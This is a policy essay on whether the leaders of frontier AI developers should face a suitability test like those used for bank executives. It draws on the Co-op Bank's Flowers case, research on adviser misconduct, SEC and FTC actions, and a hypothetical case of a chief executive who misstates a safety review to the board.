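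Three people interviewed Flowers once, for between an hour and 90 minutes, and he did not have to answer any questions in writing. They asked how he would run the board, how he would work with the chief executive and what the bank's main problems were. Adamson told the Treasury Committee that Flowers seemed to understand the issues in outline but admitted that he had not mastered the technical detail. Adamson said, when asked, that no other bank chairman or deputy he had seen appointed was as ignorant of technical matters.

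Adamson approved Flowers despite his lack of experience because the 22-member board needed someone who could control it. To compensate, Flowers agreed to appoint two deputy chairmen who knew finance, Rodney Baker-Bates and David Davies. This resembled an ancillary measure, but nobody made it a formal condition or checked whether it was working. Adamson did not meet either deputy until Baker-Bates asked to see him in July 2012. By then both had voted against the bank's plan to buy 632 branches from Lloyds and been outvoted.

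The Treasury Committee (2014) concluded that Flowers lacked "the minimum essential skills" and that the regulator should not have permitted his appointment. It called the approval system at the time "a narrow box-ticking exercise" that provided little oversight of people after they were appointed. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime later replaced that system for banks.

The FSA knew that Flowers was inexperienced and decided that this didn't matter. Adamson said that regulators would now reject Flowers on essentially the same information, because they would insist that a chairman have financial experience. Adamson defended his decision for most of the hearing but eventually accepted that, with hindsight, the FSA had got it wrong.

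Adamson was also surprised by how Flowers performed in front of MPs, and remembered him as much more articulate and cogent in 2010. Other assessors had been impressed too. The Independent's *'Psychometric tests' landed Co-op Bank job for Paul Flowers* reports that Baker-Bates, who had wanted the chairmanship himself, was told that Flowers "did very well on the psychometric tests". Davies told the Treasury Committee that an outside review of the board in 2010 had judged Flowers a very good chairman. These assessments may all have been accurate, since a person can chair a meeting well without understanding the bank, but they should have tested whether he understood it.

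Flowers may not have caused the bank's near-collapse. The Treasury Committee blamed the bank's loan losses mainly on poor lending by the bank and by Britannia, a building society it had merged with in 2009, before Flowers became chairman. Davies thought another chairman might also have pursued the Lloyds branches.

The FSA knew much less about Flowers' conduct than about his experience. It checked criminal records and regulatory history but, as far as Adamson was aware, saw no evidence that the bank had made its own checks. Flowers had disclosed a 1981 conviction, which the FSA considered irrelevant to the job. At the hearing, an MP raised a second conviction, for drink-driving in 1990, which Adamson did not know about. Adamson complained that nobody who knew about Flowers' other misconduct had told the regulator.

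The FCA later banned Flowers from the financial services industry for lack of integrity. As chairman, he had used his work phone to call a premium-rate chat line and his work email to exchange sexually explicit messages and discuss illegal drugs, although he had already been warned about earlier misconduct. After he left, he was also convicted of possessing drugs. Most of this happened after the FSA approved him, so no check in 2010 could have found it.

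One of Adamson's two fellow interviewers later became a director of the Co-operative Bank. Adamson said he had known this colleague for some time, considered him a man of integrity and thought it healthy for people to move between regulators and banks. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced the interview. But a regulator that screens others for conflicts of interest could reasonably make its interviewers wait before joining a bank whose chairman they have approved.

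### Whether past misconduct predicts more

Supervisors look for records of past misconduct to assess honesty, which makes sense only if people with such records are more likely to offend again. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) tested this using the public disciplinary histories of American financial advisers. The data covered about 1.2 million people between 2005 and 2015, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*.

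About 7% of financial advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once. International Adviser reports that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

These figures also suggest roughly how much a ban on past offenders could achieve. If the 7% of advisers with past misconduct are five times as likely as average to offend, they commit about 35% of new misconduct (0.07 × 5). Banning all of them would prevent about a third of it if their replacements behaved perfectly, and people with clean records would still commit the rest. The ban would also end the careers of many people who would never have offended again. Some of them may have done nothing wrong the first time, because the study counts customer complaints that firms settled without admitting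 fault.

About half of financial advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. If the other half stayed at their firms, about 72% of the whole group were still working in the industry a year later. Those who moved tended to join less reputable firms. Egan and colleagues conclude that rehiring partly undoes the discipline that individual firms impose, and that firms with persistent misconduct coexist with firms that have clean records.

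This is an argument for giving the decision to a regulator that covers the whole industry, since otherwise an adviser dismissed by one firm can be hired by another. It also shows that publishing records isn't enough, because any employer could already look these up. But advisers deal with many customers, whose complaints create records, while a chief executive who misleads a board of six people may leave no record.

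### Competence, conflicts of interest and honesty

The case for fit-and-proper tests is strongest on competence. Experience is easy to verify, and supervisors' doubts about it predicted lower profits in the ECB study. Flowers' approval shows that a supervisor also has to be willing to act on what it finds. But experience doesn't guarantee good judgment, and several of the banks that failed in 2008 were run by experienced bankers.

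The evidence on conflicts of interest is encouraging but more limited. Conflicts were the other main source of the lower returns, and the study's results on binding measures are consistent with supervisors being able to fix them. It is less clear why conflicts reduced profits. Directors with outside interests may have steered business towards them, or may have had to leave whenever the board discussed them, which would deprive the board of a useful opinion without any wrongdoing. Supervisors can also act only on conflicts they know about, and a candidate who hides one is also being dishonest.

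It is largely unknown whether the tests keep out dishonest people. The study of advisers supports refusing people with a record of misconduct, but it does not show that people without one are honest. Jes Staley had regulatory approval when he misled the FCA about Jeffrey Epstein, and the FCA learned the truth from Staley's former employer.

The ECB could use data it already holds to check whether appointees whose reputations had raised concerns were more likely to be caught misleading someone later. If even one in 200 of the 15,537 appointees had been caught, there would be about 78 cases to study. The main difficulty is that supervisors watch people they have doubts about more closely, so they would catch more of those people's lies even if everyone lied equally often.

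## What a suitability test for AI developers would need

American law has no fit-and-proper test for the people who run frontier developers. Officials have several powers over individual executives, but can use most of them only after something has gone wrong.

### Powers that already reach lab leaders

The SEC's Regulation S-K requires companies listed in the United States to disclose certain legal events from the past ten years if they are material to the "ability or integrity" of a director or executive officer. These include bankruptcies, criminal convictions, pending prosecutions and court findings that the person broke securities law. The rule applies to Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and now Anthropic, and will apply to OpenAI if it goes public. But investors can read the disclosure and elect the person anyway, and no official decides whether the person is suitable.

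A court can go further and bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC has to show that the person committed securities fraud and that their conduct demonstrates "unfitness" to serve. Elizabeth Holmes accepted a ten-year bar and gave up voting control of Theranos in March 2018, when she settled the SEC's civil case without admitting or denying its allegations. But the bar did not apply to Theranos because it was a private company, and Holmes remained its chief executive until prosecutors charged her three months later. The head of a private AI developer could also stay in office despite such a bar.

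The SEC also sought a bar against Musk. In August 2018 he tweeted that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for fraud the following month, alleging that he had not agreed the main terms with any investor, and settled two days later. Musk gave up Tesla's chairmanship for at least three years but remained chief executive. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Tesla agreed to add two independent directors and to oversee what he published about the company. Musk neither admitted nor denied the allegations. He has since said that he had the funding, and that he settled because Tesla's banks might otherwise have cut off its credit. In a later lawsuit by shareholders, a judge ruled that the tweet was false and reckless, but the jury found Musk not liable.

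The settlement left Musk in his job and added controls on him, as an ancillary measure does in banking. The controls were too vague at first. In February 2019 Musk tweeted a production forecast without a lawyer's approval, and the SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt. He argued that the tweet only repeated public information. The two sides then agreed on a list of subjects that needed approval, a list they could have written into the original settlement.

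The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can make executives testify under oath. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported. The FTC is investigating whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, not whether their leaders are fit for their jobs. But the testimony could give a later assessor dated, sworn statements to compare with the companies' records.

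An FTC order can also bind a person who moves to another company. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly, the FTC ordered its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at any future company he ran that held personal data on more than 25,000 people. A similar order could require a lab leader who had concealed test results to send test results directly to the board of any future employer.

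In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions from OpenAI that limit what Altman and its other leaders can do, without requiring anyone to decide whether Altman is honest. The safety committee can halt a model's release. When directors of the business decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' returns. OpenAI must also give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

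### Who and what the current proposals would examine

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis, July 2026) proposes a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, member-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. It also licenses individual securities professionals (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Brokers must register, pass examinations and answer standard questions about criminal charges, customer complaints and regulatory findings. Federal law disqualifies people with certain records, including any felony conviction in the past ten years. A firm that still wants to employ such a person must apply to FINRA, which can refuse or require special supervision.

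Hassabis's plan keeps FINRA's structure but not its licensing of individuals. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the review to sell in the United States. Hassabis mentions "vetting key personnel" only as a practice the proposed body would encourage. The phrase comes right after cybersecurity in his list, so he probably means checking staff who could steal a model, not assessing the chief executive.

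The Trump administration considered a similar regulator that summer, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order went no further.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that can block releases from its first day. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. None of the five is a check on who leads a company. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports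 that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

Three longer blueprints come closer to examining leaders. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published one in June, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses OpenAI's blueprint line by line.

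| Blueprint | What officials or auditors would examine | Provision closest to a test of leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models, risk reports and outside evaluations | Companies name an accountable officer and may not make intentionally false statements about compliance |
| OpenAI, as described by Khan | Models before release, and compliance once a year | Auditors review internal controls and governance |
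| ARI | Models and safety practices, using permanent teams like those that supervise the largest American banks | Companies name a responsible officer and face penalties for knowingly false statements |

Naming an officer is useful only if the officer has power. Neither Anthropic nor ARI specifies that the officer must be the chief executive, so a company could name a head of safety who cannot stop a release. The chief executive could then overrule that person and leave them to answer for the result.

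Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate the few companies at the frontier instead of individual models, and should cover their procedures as well as their products. They leave open what the law should require of those companies, so a suitability test would fit their proposal. They cite finance and insurance as industries already regulated this way, and regulators there often assess executives too.

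*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. A certifier could make suitable leadership a condition of certification, but a leader with something to hide could decline to apply and accept the legal risk.

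Industry funding is a bigger problem for a test of leaders than for a test of models. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role alongside public oversight. FINRA's rules require its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) warns that public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest. Because there are so few frontier developers, an industry-funded body would be judging the people who decide whether to fund it. A public agency should therefore assess leaders even if an industry body tests their models.

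### A test built from existing parts

The test needs to define which companies and people it covers. Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. ARI's would cover those that have used at least 10²⁶ operations on one model and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Ball and Ramakrishnan think computing power is a poor threshold because new methods can make a small model as capable as a large one. They suggest using total spending on research or computing instead.

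Within those companies, the test should cover anyone who can order or stop the training, internal use or release of a frontier model, whatever their title. A controlling shareholder who directs the work would count, as in British banking since April 2026. The head of safety and the members of any committee that can block a release would also count, since they may have to refuse the chief executive.

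An assessment would begin when a company proposed someone for one of these roles, or when the company first came under the law. Reopening it would require a specific event, such as a court finding or a document that contradicts the leader's account of a safety test. A staff report would count if it described something an investigator could check. A suspicious result from speech-analysis software or a list of bad forecasts would not be enough.

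Every candidate would answer the same written questions about past investigations, conflicts of interest and statements to earlier boards. They would sign the answers and have a duty to correct them later. The assessor would also ask former employers why the candidate left. Brokerage firms already have to file a form with FINRA giving the reason when a registered employee leaves.

The most valuable evidence would be records that staff make before anyone knows there will be a dispute. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording, for each consequential decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened next. A supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see only a summary. The record would include the name of any decision-maker who overrode a warning, but the supervisor would keep the challenger's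 name confidential.

To avoid outcome bias, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers ask whether the decision-maker stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. Leaders judged only by results may behave like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

An auditor could also check a random sample of each leader's statements. Nine leaders are too few to measure the accuracy of a test of character, but each makes many claims about safety to directors, officials and the public. Suppose an auditor picks 60 claims at random, compares them with the company's records and finds all are true. If 5% of the leader's claims were false, the chance of that result would be about 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰). The sample could easily miss one very important lie, so the assessor would still need reports from staff.

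### How much proof to require

The right standard of proof depends on what the assessor intends to do. Let *p* be the probability that an allegation is true. Let *R* be the harm done by imposing a measure on a leader who did nothing wrong, and *L* the harm done by not imposing it on one who did. Imposing it does less expected harm when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*)

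Requiring a second person to check a leader's safety statements does little harm to an innocent leader. If failing to act on a true allegation would do nine times as much harm as acting on a false one, the check is worthwhile once the probability that the allegation is true exceeds 10%. Removing the leader does much more harm if the allegation is false. If that harm equals the harm of keeping a leader who did what was alleged, removal makes sense only when the allegation is more likely true than not.

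If fear of a catastrophe made *L* so large that even a faint suspicion justified removal, a rival could remove any leader by making an accusation. *L* also depends on who would take over, because removing a dishonest leader prevents little harm if the replacement is no better.

A workable rule would require reasonable grounds for a light measure, and proof on the balance of probabilities for removal or a ban. New candidates would have to satisfy the assessor that they are suitable, as in British banking. The law should also cover recklessly misleading statements, since it is often easier to prove that someone knew a statement might mislead than that they intended it to.

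| Finding | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| The person lacks knowledge or time | Training, an experienced deputy or fewer outside posts |
| The person made an honest error because staff passed on wrong information | Staff send test results directly to independent directors |
| The person made a false statement through carelessness | A second officer checks the person's safety statements for a year |
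| The person recklessly misled the board or a regulator | Loss of authority over releases, or removal in a serious case |
| The person lied about a serious safety matter or hid evidence | Removal and a ban for a fixed number of years |

A leader should be able to appeal to a court that hears the evidence afresh. In urgent cases the assessor could suspend a leader's power to approve releases, but should soon have to defend the suspension to a judge. ARI's plan for dangerous models, a useful precedent, would let senior officials halt a developer's work immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

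Approval would last only for the job in question, and the assessor would review it every few years. If a candidate withdrew because of a serious concern, the assessor would keep a confidential record of the concern and the candidate's reply, so that it would know about the concern if another AI developer tried to appoint the same person. Someone under a ban could apply to have it lifted early if new evidence emerged.

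### An unfinished safety review

In a hypothetical case, a chief executive tells the board on 3 March that the safety review of a new model is complete, and the company releases the model a week later. In April the directors receive an anonymous report that the review did not finish until 24 March. The report includes the review's reference number. The model has done no harm.

The assessor orders the company to preserve its records and obtains the review log, the board minutes and the messages between the chief executive and the head of safety. Before revealing any of this, the assessor asks the chief executive to explain in writing what "complete" meant and who had said so. The chief executive then sees all the evidence and has two weeks to reply.

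The log proves that the statement was false, but not that the chief executive knew. The answer depends on a message that the head of safety sent on 2 March:

- It reported that the review was complete, because the head of safety had confused two versions of the model. The chief executive made an honest error. From now on, staff must send review logs directly to the independent directors.
- It reported that two tests were still running and would probably pass. The chief executive read this and told the board the review was complete anyway. That was at least reckless if the chief executive realised the directors might rely on it. The chief executive loses authority over releases for a year, and a second such statement would lead to removal.
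- It reported the two unfinished tests, and the chief executive replied by telling staff to delete them from the board's slides. This is strong evidence of deliberate deception and justifies removal and a ban.

If the message is missing, the assessor may be unable to tell what the chief executive knew. The company should then pay a penalty for failing to keep the record, but the message's absence does not prove that the chief executive lied. It would be different if the chief executive had deleted the message after the order to preserve it.

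The model's good behaviour does not excuse a false statement, because the directors still lost the chance to decide whether to wait. But the statement should not count against the chief executive if the evidence shows it was an honest error.

The suitability test is weaker on judgment. If the review had been complete and the model had failed one of its 40 tests, the chief executive might have told the board and still recommended release. That would be honest, and the assessor could check whether the chief executive had considered the failure and answered any objections. The assessor would leave the board or a safety regulator to decide whether the risk was worth taking, unless the chief executive's reasoning was so poor that no competent person could defend it.

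### Founders who cannot be replaced

A ban is hard to enforce against a founder who controls the company's votes. Musk's special shares would let him choose his own successor at SpaceX. Staff may also quit if a founder is removed, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. An assessor might then have to choose between leaving an unsuitable leader in place and throwing the company into chaos, which could make powerful models less safe.

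A regulator can limit a founder's power without forcing the founder to leave. It could transfer decisions about releases to an independent officer, or suspend the founder's votes on appointments to the safety committee. British bank regulators can already suspend the voting rights of shareholders who acquire control without approval, and Holmes gave up voting control of Theranos to settle an SEC enforcement case. Companies should also have to prepare a successor, which would weaken a founder's threat to leave. A founder could still put informal pressure on staff, so the independent officer would need a secure contract and direct access to the regulator.

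### Assessors without enough expertise

Few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model, and developers can usually pay them more than a government can. Hiring former employees of one developer would give the assessor the necessary knowledge but might bias decisions about that developer's competitors. ARI would restrict staff movement between examiners and developers, but such limits make recruitment harder.

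An honesty test needs less technical knowledge than a safety test. Investigators can establish whether a chief executive read a warning and then told the board there wasn't one, even if they could not have run the test that produced the warning. They would still need engineers to explain what the warning meant and whether a misleading summary was an easy mistake to make. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could supply some of that knowledge. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the industry.

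### Jensen Huang and political misuse

A government that can decide who runs an AI company can reward its friends and punish its critics. Recent events at Nvidia, which designs many of the chips frontier developers use, show how informally a government can influence an appointment.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone who had suspected ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board, citing input from the US government, said his return posed no national security risk. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. On 3 December he apologised to a Senate committee for falling short of company standards, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from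 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, and that senators signalled they would continue investigating.

The government may have given the board accurate advice, and a board would be foolish to ignore intelligence about its chief executive. But outsiders cannot tell what standard officials applied, what evidence they had or whether they would have treated a critic of the president in the same way. A politically motivated official could misuse a suitability test to clear allies as well as to remove opponents.

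Published criteria and written reasons would make either kind of misuse easier to detect. The assessor should also have to ask every leader the same questions and log any contact with politicians about a case. Fixed terms may not be enough to protect assessors from dismissal. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, who were serving fixed terms.

Requiring court approval would be stronger protection. One option in Anthropic's framework would let an agency impose remedies on a developer only by suing, and only for violations on a fixed list. Another would forbid treating developers differently for reasons unrelated to their models' test results or dangerous capabilities. Read literally, the second would prevent an agency from acting against a company over its leader's lies, so Congress would need to make an exception.

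Opponents can reasonably reply that AI companies already face arbitrary political power. ARI reported in August that the administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A legal test with a right of appeal could improve on private pressure if it replaced that pressure rather than adding to it.

### Legal limits

The US Constitution would restrict the test. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that a state could bar someone from practising law only for reasons rationally connected to their fitness to do so. A similar rule for lab leaders would allow questions about lying to regulators but probably not about unpopular opinions. In 1965 the court struck down a law that barred members of the Communist Party from leading trade unions, because Congress had punished a group without a trial. Congress therefore could not safely pass a law declaring Altman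 or Musk unfit.

The court also ruled in 2024 that the SEC must bring a fraud case before a jury if it wants to fine someone. An AI agency would probably face the same limit on fines for lying. A ban on holding a particular job might not require a jury, but the person facing it would certainly argue that it does.

Free speech law protects some false statements, especially in political debate, so a lab leader's predictions about the future of humanity would be poor grounds for a ban. The government can much more freely punish fraud and knowing lies to officials. The test should therefore focus on statements to regulators, directors and investors, and treat a leader's interviews mainly as a reason to ask further questions.

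### Leaders in other countries

An American regulator could not remove the head of a Chinese developer, but it could bar that developer from the American market, as Hassabis proposes for models that fail his tests, whatever their country of origin. The company could still keep training models for its own use, and anyone could download a model whose weights it had published. A strict American test might also encourage other governments to reject American executives on weak grounds.

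The objection is stronger against rules that slow development than against a suitability test. Answering questions and keeping good records would take little of a developer's time, so an American company would not fall far behind a Chinese one by complying. Countries that trust one another's procedures could share the work, as bank supervisors do when a candidate has worked abroad. Hassabis, for example, works in London for an American parent company, so British and American assessors could use one questionnaire and exchange the evidence. The test would still not cover the leaders of Chinese companies. That gap is a reason to seek an agreement between governments, but it does not justify ignoring dishonesty at home.

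### Constraining leaders instead of judging them

James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, argued in 1788 that government needs internal checks because neither rulers nor the people they govern are angels. By that argument, the public would be safer if no AI leader had enough power for their character to matter much. For example, one person might have the authority to propose a release and another to stop it, while outside evaluators check the evidence.

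Constraints have advantages over a suitability test. They can catch sincere mistakes as well as lies, and they keep working if an honest leader becomes less honest after gaining power. They also require fewer guesses about what someone is thinking. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, each let the other's inspectors visit its missile sites, so neither needed to believe that the other was honest.

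However, constraints also depend on the people who enforce them. The code of ethics at Enron, the American energy company, restricted executives' outside dealings. In 1999 the board twice waived this restriction so that Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. The directors required extra controls, but nobody applied them properly, and Fastow used the partnerships to disguise the company's finances and enrich himself.

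Even very good verification achieves little if nobody acts on the results. Suppose evaluators detect 90% of false safety claims, but the official who can stop a release acts on only half of those. Then 55% of the false claims have no consequence (1 − 0.9 × 0.5). Detecting every false claim would reduce that only to 50%, whereas replacing the official with one who always acted would reduce it to 10%. The character of the people who enforce the constraints can therefore matter more than that of the chief executive.

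Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather reform institutions than judge individuals, but they accept that any arrangement needs identifiable people with the authority to act. They also argue that a power to stop a system is unproven until someone has used it or tested it in front of an independent observer. A regulator could run such a test by asking the safety officer to halt a training run without warning the chief executive. The regulator would then check whether the run stopped and how the chief executive treated the officer afterwards.

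Madison also thought constraints were not enough. Later in 1788 he told Virginia's ratifying convention that no form of government could make people secure if they had no virtue at all. Some economists add that rules designed for dishonest people can weaken honest people's sense of responsibility, so that they do only what the rules require.

Constraints on leaders should provide most of the protection, because they can limit the harm from bad judgment, and a suitability test can hardly measure judgment. The test can then focus on conduct that would disable the constraints, such as lying to the safety committee, hiding records from evaluators or punishing someone for refusing to approve a release. Investigators can prove such conduct with documents and witnesses, and a leader who does these things is dangerous even in a well-designed company.

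Lawmakers could begin with duties to tell directors and regulators the truth about safety and to keep records of important decisions. These duties would immediately make outside verification more reliable, and they would give a future assessor better evidence than a leader's reputation.
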